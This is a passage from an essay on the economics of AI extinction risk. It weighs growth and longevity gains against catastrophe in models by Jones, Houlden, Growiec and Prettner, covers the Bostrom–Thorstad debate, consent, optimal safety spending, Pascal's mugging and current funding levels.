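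Amodei's other proposal would move it further. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. According to Lifland, the longer wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

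In an earlier essay, Amodei hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two". A 60-day rule would provide between a twelfth and a sixth of that time if every leading company followed it.

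## What the benefits are worth, and to whom

The timing models mostly measure AI's benefits in years of life. AI might also make people much richer, so a society deciding how much danger to accept has to weigh extra income against the chance that everyone dies. The Stanford economist Charles Jones proposed a way to do this in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), later published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

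### Growth against extinction

In Jones's simplest model, AI makes the economy grow at a rate g but carries a yearly risk δ of human extinction. Society chooses how many years to run the AI, then switches it off, keeps the wealth and faces no further danger.

Each extra year of use permanently raises everyone's consumption (what they spend on goods and services) by a proportion g. It also brings a chance δ of losing everything. To compare the two, Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption and calls it v. If people value a year of life at six times what they spend in a year, v is 6. The expected loss from another year of AI is then δ × v and the gain is g, so it pays to continue until

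v = g/δ

The size of the population and the weight given to the future cancel out because they multiply the loss and the gain equally. As people get richer, they have more to lose and an extra dollar does less for them, so v rises and the AI eventually stops being worth the risk.

The starting value of v comes from the value of a statistical life, the sum a government will spend to prevent one expected death. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, which is about the American figure. This doesn't mean anyone would sell their life for that price. Jones divides the $10 million by the 40 years a 40-year-old has left, which makes a year of life worth $250,000. Dividing that by average American consumption, about $40,000 a year, gives a starting v of about 6.

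Jones then sets g at 10%, five times the usual American growth rate, and tries two made-up values of δ. If δ is 1%, g/δ is 10, so the AI should run until v, the value of a year of life, has risen from 6 to 10. If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5, which v already exceeds, so the AI should not run at all.

How long v takes to reach 10 depends on how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. Jones starts with logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, whether it takes someone from $20,000 to $40,000 or from $2 million to $4 million. The first and last rows below are Jones's results, and the middle two follow from the same formula.

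| Yearly extinction risk | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 1.25% | 20 | 7.4-fold | 22% |
| 1.6% | 2.5 | 1.3-fold | 4% |
| 2% | 0 | none | 0% |

A 55-fold rise is about the difference between living standards in the poorest countries and in the United States today. But a one-in-three chance of extinction is an enormous risk, and the expected gain from taking it is surprisingly small. On the model's scale, life today is worth 6 and life after the boom is worth 10, so a two-thirds chance of the boom is worth 6.7, a gain of 0.7. Stopping after 20 years would give almost 80% of that gain at an 18% risk of extinction.

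The answer is also too sensitive to δ to guide policy. Experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differ about eightfold, and a twofold difference in δ is enough to change the answer from 40 years of use to none.

### Why extra wealth loses value so fast

The coefficient of relative risk aversion measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. It is 1 for logarithmic utility, and most work in macroeconomics uses 1 or more. If it is 2 and δ is 1%, the AI should run for only 4.5 years, during which consumption rises by 57%, and the accepted risk of extinction falls to 4%. If the coefficient is 3, the risk falls to 2%. Even if it is 1.5, the same formula gives only about 8%, so accepting a one-in-three risk depends on extra money losing its value unusually slowly.

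With a coefficient of 2, well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. A life at today's average is worth 6. Doubling consumption raises that to 6.5, doubling it again to 6.75, and unlimited wealth to 7. Someone who already has food, a home and medical care would risk a life worth 6 to gain at most 1.

This limit explains why the break-even risk is only 7.1% in Jones's second model, in which AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once in return for a one-time risk of extinction. Going from 6 to 7 would by itself justify a risk of one in seven, but people would have got richer anyway at 2% a year, which halves the gain.

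Houlden, whose extension of the model is discussed below, reports an objection by Philip Trammell that new products can raise the limit. A king a thousand years ago could not buy antibiotics at any price, so unlimited wealth was worth less then than it is now. If AI invents things as valuable as antibiotics, a formula calibrated on today's goods will undervalue them.

### Why longer life changes the answer

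Medical benefits don't lose value the way extra wealth does. A hundredth healthy year can be worth as much to a person as the fiftieth, while the hundredth million dollars adds little. Markus' Academy's notes on a lecture Jones gave in May 2023 describe the choice as "lives vs lives" instead of lives against consumption.

In the second model, people without AI have a 1% chance of dying each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Jones considers an AI that halves this chance, doubling life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the break-even risk.

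| Risk aversion | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite wealth, same death rate | Infinite wealth, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Longer life accounts for most of the difference. If each year counts 1% less than the one before and 1% of people die each year, the value of the future is proportional to 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50. Halving the death rate raises it to 1/0.015, or about 67. Since 50 is three-quarters of 67, a 25% risk breaks even without any extra wealth. Bostrom's go/no-go calculation uses the same logic, with a much longer life as the benefit.

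The 20% risk that Ord's figures imply is therefore far too high if AI only makes people richer and they have a risk aversion of 2 or 3, but acceptable if AI also halves the death rate. Anyone who defends a risk that large has to defend that medical forecast.

Jones also tried giving more weight to the future, which normally makes people more cautious about extinction. With infinite wealth and no medical gain, the break-even risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at a risk aversion of 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the break-even risk rises above 90%, because Jones holds the birth rate fixed and fewer deaths then make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling the length of life justifies a risk of up to 50%.

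Even 50% is hard to accept as advice for people who care about the distant future. The comparison assumes that a society without AI never reduces its death rate, even after a thousand years of medicine. If the cures would arrive eventually, refusing the gamble only delays them. Jones acknowledges that waiting for a safer AI may be better and that safety work could lower the risk. He examined safety spending in a separate 2025 model.

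### Growth without AI, and pauses

In Jones's simple model, the economy grows only while the AI is running. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension*, Tom Houlden instead let consumption grow at 2% a year after the AI is switched off, and spread the risk over time. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the optimal time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15, which cut the total risk from about 31% to 14%. In another case, it was no longer worth running the AI at all. The change mattered much less when AI growth was 30% a year, because 2% growth is a poor substitute for 30%.

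Houlden also considered a six-month pause before AI brings 30% growth, assuming the pause would lower the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause helped only when risk aversion was low and either the future counted heavily or the risk fell to 0.9%. At best, it raised the expected value of the future by 3.27%. In the cases where it didn't help, the harm from delaying growth outweighed the benefit of the extra safety.

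When Houlden used the model to find the best length for a pause, the result was no pause in most cases, five years in one and 13 years in another. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind those figures. The program had been finding local optima, so it could settle on a choice that was better than any similar one and miss a much better choice further away, such as a long pause. With the corrected code, pausing is best in more cases. The original results are therefore not evidence that pauses are rarely worthwhile.

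### Bostrom's argument for patience

Growth and cures benefit people who live to see them, but on the impersonal view the largest benefit of surviving is the lives of everyone who might come later. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that each year humanity delays settling space, it loses a vast number of lives that people could have lived there. He still concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a small fraction of what is possible, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the future could last a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about ten million years, or 1% of that time.

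Thorstad objects that humanity may not have a billion years to lose. In *High risk, low reward*, he returns to a world where the risk of extinction stays at 20% every century. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth about five years of human existence rather than ten million.

The argument still fails if later centuries are more valuable than this one. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century from now is ten times as valuable as this one, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth only half as much as the present century. Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, adds that common estimates of what is at stake leave out the risks in later centuries and assume a vast population, though demographers expect the population to decline.

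Bostrom's argument therefore holds only if the dangerous period is short and lasting safety follows. The next table, from *High risk, low reward*, gives the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%, measured in centuries like the present one.

| Risk per century after the danger ends | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
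| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3 |

Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

He also examines reasons to expect lasting safety. Humanity might become wiser, but a government of all countries would care about at most twenty times as many people as a large country's government does now, too small a change to reduce the risk by a factor of thousands. Richer societies might spend more on safety, as Aschenbrenner argues, but new technology is a bigger source of danger than consumption, and each country would rather leave the expense to others. Space colonies would protect people from asteroids, but probably not from a hostile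 superintelligence, at least until they were many light years apart.

### Could AI end the dangerous period?

Thorstad leaves out the possibility that a superintelligence might end the dangerous period, because it would take too long to discuss. That is a large omission for anyone deciding whether to build a superintelligence.

In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a 2024 reply, Matthew Rendall writes that AI is largely a transition risk and that a benign superintelligence might also suppress the other risks. He puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5–10%. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, he replied that the figure was his subjective judgement. In an earlier reply, *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), he suspected that humanity would not last without a "real game-changer".

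His better-supported point is that uncertainty about the risk of extinction raises the estimated chance of a long future. At a risk of 0.1% a year, the figure used in Britain's Stern Review of climate economics, humanity has a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the risk might be ten times lower, which would make the chance 37%. Someone who finds the two figures equally credible should average the two chances, which gives about 18%, nearly all of it from Ng's lower figure.

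Richard Yetter Chappell builds a general rule on this kind of reasoning in *Rule high stakes in, not out* (2025). A 1% chance of an extremely long future is enough to make the expected stakes high, even if there is a 99% chance that the future ends soon. To rule out high stakes, Thorstad would have to show that lasting safety is vanishingly unlikely, not merely unlikely.

Thorstad replied in a 2025 blog post, *Epistemics (Part 10)*, that nobody is entitled to give lasting safety a 1% probability by default. Lasting safety requires that risk is high now, falls within a few centuries to a ten-thousandth or less of its present level, and stays there for perhaps a million years. He argued that people can invent endless hypotheses about the distant future, such as one in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, and that most must have tiny probabilities because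 they exclude one another. Chappell responded in the comments that Thorstad's own starting assumptions need defending too.

Both are right about the other's burden of proof. An invented example shows how much depends on details nobody can know. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1/2 this century, 1/3 in the next, 1/4 in the one after, and so on. Humanity's expected survival over the next billion years is then about 16 centuries. If each of those risks is halved, it rises to about 7,000 centuries, which makes the future more than 400 times as valuable.

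The more someone believes that superintelligence would end all other dangers, the more they should value surviving its arrival, and the stronger the case for taking time to make it safe. But the same belief makes the risk of other catastrophes during the delay matter more. Someone who thinks danger will stay high whatever happens has much less reason to wait for the sake of the distant future, and should care mostly about people alive now and in the next few centuries.

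Survival may not be all that matters for later generations. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes Bostrom's rule of thumb that people acting for the general good should maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, arguing that many other ways of improving the distant future could be about as valuable. A choice about AI might leave humanity alive and flourishing but far short of the best future it could have had.

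### Who gains and who bears the risk

Jones models everyone as an average American who shares equally in the gains. Extinction would kill everyone, but the extra wealth might not reach everyone, and its value also depends on how it is divided.

With a risk aversion of 2, society accepts a 4% risk of death for 57% more consumption. If everyone starts out equal and shares the gain, average well-being rises from 6 to 6.36, and the gamble is just worth taking. If a tenth of the population receives the whole gain, their consumption rises almost sevenfold, while everyone else bears the same risk and gains nothing. Average well-being then reaches only 6.09, and the expected value after allowing for the risk is 5.8, which is lower than the 6 society would have without AI.

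Even with equal shares, people at different incomes would accept different levels of risk. On the same assumptions, v is 2.5 for someone with half the average American consumption and 13 for someone with twice the average. The first would start using an AI with a yearly extinction risk of up to 4%, while the second would do so only if the risk were below about 0.8%. This agrees with Bostrom's claim that the poor have more reason to want AI soon.

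But the formula can't be applied to much lower incomes. Below about $5,700 a year, it gives life a negative value, which would mean that poor people have no reason to fear extinction. Billions of people live on less than that, and they plainly don't think they would be better off dead. It would be wrong to use numbers taken from American wages and safety rules to claim that the world's poor would accept the gamble.

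### Consent and what people want

Häggström wants developers to have the consent of most of the world's population. But a cancer patient hoping for a cure hasn't consented to a delay either, and nobody proposes to give every patient a veto over delays. Many people think it is worse to impose a new danger than to leave an old one in place. That view puts more of the burden of justification on the developers, but the patient's claim still counts.

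Governments already let people impose some risks on others without their consent, as when drivers endanger pedestrians. This is tolerable because the risk from each trip is tiny, most people benefit from road transport, and an injured pedestrian can claim compensation. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate, so any agreement has to be made before the risk is taken.

Elected governments usually give consent on behalf of their citizens. For AI, a few companies and the governments that oversee them, mainly in the United States and China, decide whether to take a risk that falls on everyone. Americans are about 4% of humanity, and their votes can't authorize a danger to the rest. Children can't vote at all. Thorstad mentions commissioners and citizens' assemblies that speak for future generations, who can't express a view themselves, but these bodies have nowhere near the power to stop a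 large AI company.

In opinion polls, far more Americans say AI development is moving too fast than too slowly. Opinion elsewhere is more mixed, and people in Asia and Latin America tend to be more hopeful about AI than people in Europe and North America.

These results make it hard to claim that the American public has asked for the present pace of AI development. They don't show how much slower people want it to be, or what they would give up to slow it down. Someone may say "too fast" because they worry about jobs or scams, and still want a cancer drug next year. People could also want AI to slow down whether they think the risk of extinction is 1% or 50%, and no poll can establish which estimate is correct.

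A pollster could ask what chance of extinction people would accept for a doubled lifespan, and whether their answer changes if the rich get the cures first. That would test Häggström's guess that most people would refuse even a 1% chance. The wording would need care, because people give very different answers about extinction when a question uses odds instead of percentages.

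## Whether a small risk justifies spending, and how to divide money among risks

A precaution is worth its cost only if the amount it reduces the risk, multiplied by the value of what could be lost, exceeds that cost. People who want more work on AI safety sometimes argue that any chance of extinction above zero justifies it, but that chance alone isn't enough, because the spending may do nothing to reduce it.

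Suppose a $10 billion programme lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 340 million Americans by 1 in 100,000. On average it saves 3,400 American lives, at about $3 million each. That is well below the $10 million value of a statistical life, so the programme is worth its cost. If it lowers the chance by only 1 in a million, each life costs about $29 million, and the same money would save more people elsewhere. These figures are the same whether the total risk is 1% or 20%. The total risk matters only indirectly, because a larger risk usually leaves more for a programme to remove.

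### Jones's estimate for AI

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and works out how much a country should spend on making it safer. The danger in this model comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years. At the best level of spending,

s / (1 − s) = E × δ × V

Here s is the share of GDP that goes to safety, E is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and δ is the risk. V is the value of an average person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Dividing $10 million by average American consumption of $56,000 gives a V of about 180. With cautious guesses of 0.01 for E and 1% for δ, the right-hand side is

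0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

so the country should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

In the full model, E changes with the amount spent. Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk, and spending another year's GDP would remove half of what was left of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

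| Assumption | Best share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. The average best share was 8.1%, and in about two-thirds of the runs it was at least 1%. In 33.1% of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones concluded that the United States should spend at least 1% of its GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

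The larger percentages are hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of a life. American GDP is about $85,000 per person, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs each person about $134,000. That spending lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The calculation seems to measure the value of life in single years of consumption but mistakenly count ten years of spending as one. If so, the 1.8% is a share of one year's GDP, not of every year's for a decade, and the baseline answer is zero, because even the first $850 per person, 1% of a year's GDP, would buy only about $350 worth of safety.

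Safety spending could still be a good investment. The first dollars would pay for themselves if they were about two and a half times as effective as Jones assumes, which is quite possible for the best projects in a field with little money. But whether the spending is a good investment depends on how effective those dollars are, which nobody has measured.

### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones got the idea for the model from the pandemic. Covid-19 had a death rate of about 0.3%, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in 2020 by cutting back economic activity to avoid it. If a 0.3% risk justified that, a 1% risk from AI might justify at least as much. Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount.

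In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, adds that Covid was visibly killing people and that the cost of avoiding it was clear. The danger from AI is more speculative, and so is the benefit of spending to reduce it. Lashkari suggests climate change as another comparison, since its dangers are also in the future, though they are easier to predict. The United States spends roughly 0.6–1.2% of GDP on limiting climate change.

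The two cases also differ in who gets the protection. Someone who stayed at home in 2020 immediately lowered their own risk, but nobody can buy personal protection from a superintelligence, so each person has a reason to let others pay. The Covid figure shows that people will make large sacrifices for their own safety, but it is weak evidence of how much they would contribute to a shared research programme.

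Lashkari also doubts that safety spending can be separated from the pace of AI development, because many safety proposals would slow companies down. Cures and income would then arrive later, and Jones's calculation leaves out the loss from that delay.

### Shulman and Thornley's case for ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments can justify this spending without the appeals to future generations that are common in arguments for preventing extinction. Starting mainly from Ord's estimates, they calculate that an American has about a 1% chance of dying within a decade in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster that kills at least five billion people. That is around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

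They propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. It includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, taking American missiles off high alert, and research on AI safety. They value it as follows:

1. The package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.
2. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, so each American's risk of death falls by 0.055 points. For 330 million people, that is 181,500 lives.
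3. At $7 million each, a low official figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes only after ten years and future money counts for 7% less each year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley consider a reduction of 0.5 points more realistic. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

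The first step is the weak point. They defend it by asking readers to imagine 1,000 worlds like this one and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. That is plausible, but it is a judgement, and on the cautious assumptions the package isn't worth its cost if it reduces the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points. It also has to be about ten times as effective per dollar as the spending in Jones's model.

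A package can also pass the test even if some of its parts are worthless. Pandemic measures account for more than 90% of the costs that Shulman and Thornley itemize, and there is a good case for them without any forecast of extinction. By one estimate they cite, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad has a 1% chance of happening each year, lowering the chance to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost.

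AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion of the package. At the same cautious valuation, that money pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Spending Jones's 15.8% would require a much larger reduction in risk to break even, because the sum is much larger.

International cooperation would make more projects worthwhile. A $1 trillion project that lowered the risk by 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone on the cautious figures, but a group of countries could share the cost and count the lives saved in all of them.

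Shulman and Thornley object that arguments based on future generations imply policies voters would never accept. If losing those generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, governments should cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in extinction risk. Even someone who gives future people full weight may have other good options. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden find that in standard population models some other policies have lasting benefits at least as large for the same cost.

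### How much risk Growiec and Prettner would accept

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner ask how large a risk of immediate extinction a government should accept for faster growth. In their main example, successful AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and future well-being is discounted by 3% a year. The last column of the table, calculated from their formulas, gives the value of a year of life as a multiple of a person's annual spending.

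| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk | Implied value of a year of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | about 430 |
| 2 | 0.001% | about 47,000 |

Growiec and Prettner prefer the middle row and conclude that society should accept almost no risk. But their results imply a starting consumption of about $47,000 a year, which makes a year of life worth about $20 million in the middle row and over $2 billion in the last. Jones's figure, based on what Americans pay for safety, was $250,000. In his earlier model, people with a risk aversion of 2 would accept a 7.1% risk in return for unlimited wealth. So a limit of a few per cent could be credible, but 0.28% isn't.

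They also estimate what people would pay for safety if AI development can't be stopped. With a risk aversion of 1, a society growing at 30% a year would give up 87.5% of its consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. At that growth rate, the cut sets living standards back by only about seven years. The same cut would be a far greater sacrifice for people whose incomes grow by 2% a year, so the figure is a poor guide to present budgets.

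### The paradox of doom

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that raising the alarm about extinction could make people less willing to prevent it. Economists have long recognised that people value the future less because they may not live to see it. Having children partly offsets this, since the children will enjoy what their parents don't live to see. But extinction would kill the children too, so having descendants doesn't offset that risk.

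In the model, a family of constant size that cares equally about all its generations gives a benefit t years away a weight of

(1 − M)^t

where M is the yearly chance of extinction. The parents' own death rate drops out. If M is 0.1%, a benefit 50 years away keeps 95% of its value. If M is 2%, it keeps 36%. Someone who comes to believe the higher figure therefore has less reason to pay for anything that takes decades to work, including many ways of preventing extinction. Growiec and Prettner allow one exception: people who are confident that a measure will work expect M to fall, which restores the value of the future.

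The paradox is strongest when the danger persists year after year and when remedies are slow. It is weaker if most of the danger comes once and soon, because a precaution then removes more danger when the risk is larger. This is why doubling the initial risk raises the best level of spending in Jones's model. Fear of extinction would also add little to the impatience people already have. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future by an average of about 33% a year, so an extra percentage point would hardly be noticeable. It could matter more to governments, which discount at a few per cent.

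### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

A simple calculation illustrates Shulman and Thornley's worry about proving too much. Willis and colleagues cite an estimate that there could be 80 trillion future people. On that estimate, a measure that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves 80,000 expected lives, worth $800 billion at $10 million each. If only the eight billion people alive today count, the same measure saves eight expected lives, worth $80 million.

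Philosophers call the extreme form of this problem Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky invented it, and Bostrom later turned it into a short dialogue. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to pay you back a thousand times over tomorrow. You put the chance of this at one in a million, so you refuse. The stranger then offers ten million times what the wallet holds. If you multiply the prize by its probability, you should now hand over the wallet. Whatever probability you name, the stranger can offer a prize large enough to make the trade worthwhile, unless there is a limit to how much any prize can be worth to you.

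Ignoring any probability below some threshold leads to inconsistent decisions. Suppose a factory has 1,000 valves, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a deadly leak this year. A manager who ignores chances that small will never fix a valve, even though the chance of a leak somewhere is about 1%. Whether the danger counts would depend on whether the manager considers the valves separately or together. People who follow expected value avoid this inconsistency, and over many similar gambles they can expect to do better than people who don't.

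However, that last advantage disappears when a gamble can't be repeated. Someone who keeps staking everything on one-in-a-trillion chances will almost certainly die without winning anything. Some philosophers therefore accept a threshold despite its problems. Others hold that well-being has an upper limit, so even the largest prize can't make up for a sufficiently small probability.

One can also accept expected value and dispute the probability. The larger the promised prize, the less likely we should think the promise is to be true. And with no evidence about magicians, paying this one could just as easily anger another who would do something terrible, so the two possibilities roughly cancel. This reply seems the most useful for real decisions, because it makes the case for a measure depend on evidence that the measure is more likely to help than to harm.

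AI risk as a whole is too probable to be a Pascal's mugging. Even the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. People insure their houses against fires that are about as likely in a given year.

A single donor's effect may be tiny, however. If a $1 million gift lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million, it saves an average of 80 people alive today, at $12,500 each. The donor will almost certainly make no difference, but the same is true of someone who votes in a national election, and a thousand such gifts would lower the risk by 1 in 100,000. But nobody can tell whether the figure is 1 in 100 million, 1 in 100 billion or a slight increase in the risk. A donor who assumes the first figure because the stakes are so high is making the same mistake as the person who hands over the wallet.

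### Rules that look only at the worst case

Because the probabilities are so uncertain, some people prefer precaution to calculation. The mildest version of this approach is in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, which says that governments shouldn't use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This is compatible with cost-benefit analysis, since the measures still have to be cost-effective.

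Stronger versions ignore probability. One forbids any choice that could end in extinction. It forbids building superintelligence, which could kill everyone, but it also forbids not building it, because an engineered pandemic that superintelligence would have stopped could kill everyone. Another version, called maximin, favors the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here the worst outcome of both options is extinction, so maximin ranks them equally, even if the chance of extinction is 50% under one and 1% under the other.

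Lashkari raises the possibility of a milder rule, which is to assume the worst probability that seems plausible and then choose the best option. The invented figures below are for the total risk of extinction this century.

| Choice | Lowest plausible risk | Highest plausible risk |
|---|---|---|
| Build superintelligence now | 3% | 30% |
| Build it after 20 years of safety work | 4% | 12% |
| Never build it | 5% | 15% |

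Under this rule society should wait 20 years, because 12% is the lowest figure in the last column. Unlike the stronger versions, the rule gives an answer, and a sensible one. But it gives no weight to the lower figures, and the answer changes if someone argues that the highest plausible risk after 20 years is 20%. People who disagreed about the probabilities would also disagree about which ones are plausible.

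### Why catastrophes can't be judged one at a time

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a government can make a mistake by paying for every precaution that passes a cost-benefit test, if the precautions are large enough to affect how rich the society is. Each one leaves people with less to spend, so the next sacrifice hurts more.

In the simplest example, two future disasters would each halve consumption. People would give up as much as 40% of their consumption to prevent either one, and doing so costs 35%, so each project is worth doing by itself. But people would give up at most 60% to prevent both. After giving up the full 40% for the first project, they would have 60% left, and they would give up at most another 20 points, or a third of what remains, for the second. That is less than the 35% it costs, so they should prevent only one disaster, even though the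 two are identical.

The general rule needs two quantities for each disaster. Let w be the largest share of consumption people would give up permanently to prevent it, τ the share it would actually cost, and γ their risk aversion, which is above 1. Then

B = (1 − w)^(1 − γ) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1 − γ) − 1

B is the benefit of prevention and K the cost, both in terms of well-being. Society should choose the set of projects with the highest score, where

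score = (1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of all the (1 + K)s)

Benefits add up while costs multiply, so each further project has a harder test to pass.

In Martin and Pindyck's example, risk aversion is 2. Project X is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33%, so B is 1 and K is 0.5. Projects Y and Z are each worth 37.5% and cost 20%, so B is 0.6 and K is 0.25 for each.

| Projects | Score |
|---|---|
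| None | 1.00 |
| Y alone | 1.28 |
| X alone | 1.33 |
| X and Y | 1.39 |
| X, Y and Z | 1.37 |
| Y and Z | 1.41 |

Project X passes by itself and is the best single choice, but it isn't in the best set. A government that started with X and then added the next best project would choose X and Y and miss the better pair. With many projects, the only sure method is to compare every possible set, and ten projects can form over a thousand sets.

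The ordinary test works if risk aversion is 1, and it works well enough for a few small projects even if it isn't. A programme that costs 0.01% of GDP leaves people almost as rich as before, so governments can judge AI safety and pandemic defence separately at present levels of spending, but could not if they planned to spend 10% of GDP on each.

The model covers disasters that make survivors poorer. If people are risk-averse enough, the risk of other such disasters increases the value of preventing any one of them, because people who are already poor suffer more from a further loss. Other extinction risks reduce the value of preventing any one of them, because someone saved from a hostile AI may still die in a pandemic.

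### What the world spends now

Philanthropic spending on AI safety is growing fast. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists the main donors, and its entries add up to about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion expected in 2026. Many of the figures are guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplied about $400 million of the 2025 total. The organization's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its 2024 commitments to technical AI safety, security and training new researchers at $168 million.

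Governments contribute much less. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that the international Alignment Project it launched in July 2025 has raised £27 million. AI companies also pay for safety research, but few say how much.

Governments provide most of the money spent on the other dangers. The American figures in the table are rough amounts for the 2025 fiscal year.

| Danger | What the figure covers | Amount |
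|---|---|---|
| AI | Philanthropic grants for safety, 2025 | $550 million |
| Pandemics | Three main federal programmes for vaccines, drugs and stockpiles | $2.8 billion |
| Nuclear weapons | Energy Department work against proliferation | $2.4 billion |
| Asteroids | NASA's planetary defence budget request | just under $300 million |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the pandemic programmes also prepare for anthrax and ordinary influenza, and the nuclear figure leaves out diplomacy. Some donors favour AI much more strongly than governments do. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, gave about 86% of its $34 million to AI and 7% to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

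All these sums are far below the minimum of 1% of GDP that Jones recommends. Even the $1.8 billion expected for AI in 2026 is only about 0.006% of American GDP. Governments and donors could spend many times more on AI safety and stay within the range that Shulman and Thornley's method can justify, if they find projects that work.

### Why the next dollar matters more than the size of the risk

The superforecasters judged AI nearly 90 times as likely to cause extinction as natural hazards other than disease, yet spending on asteroids is more than half what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025. The asteroid spending may still be justified, because it buys a definite result. Once a telescope finds a large asteroid, astronomers can predict its path for decades. But they have already found most of the largest ones, so each additional dollar buys fewer discoveries of asteroids that could threaten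 civilization.

The best way to divide a budget is to give each dollar to the danger where it will do the most good, given what others already spend. In the following invented example, the risk of extinction is 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics. The table shows how many percentage points each successive $1 billion would take off each risk.

| Spending | AI safety | Pandemic defence |
|---|---|---|
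| First $1 billion | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| Second | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| Third | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Fourth | 0.007 | 0.004 |

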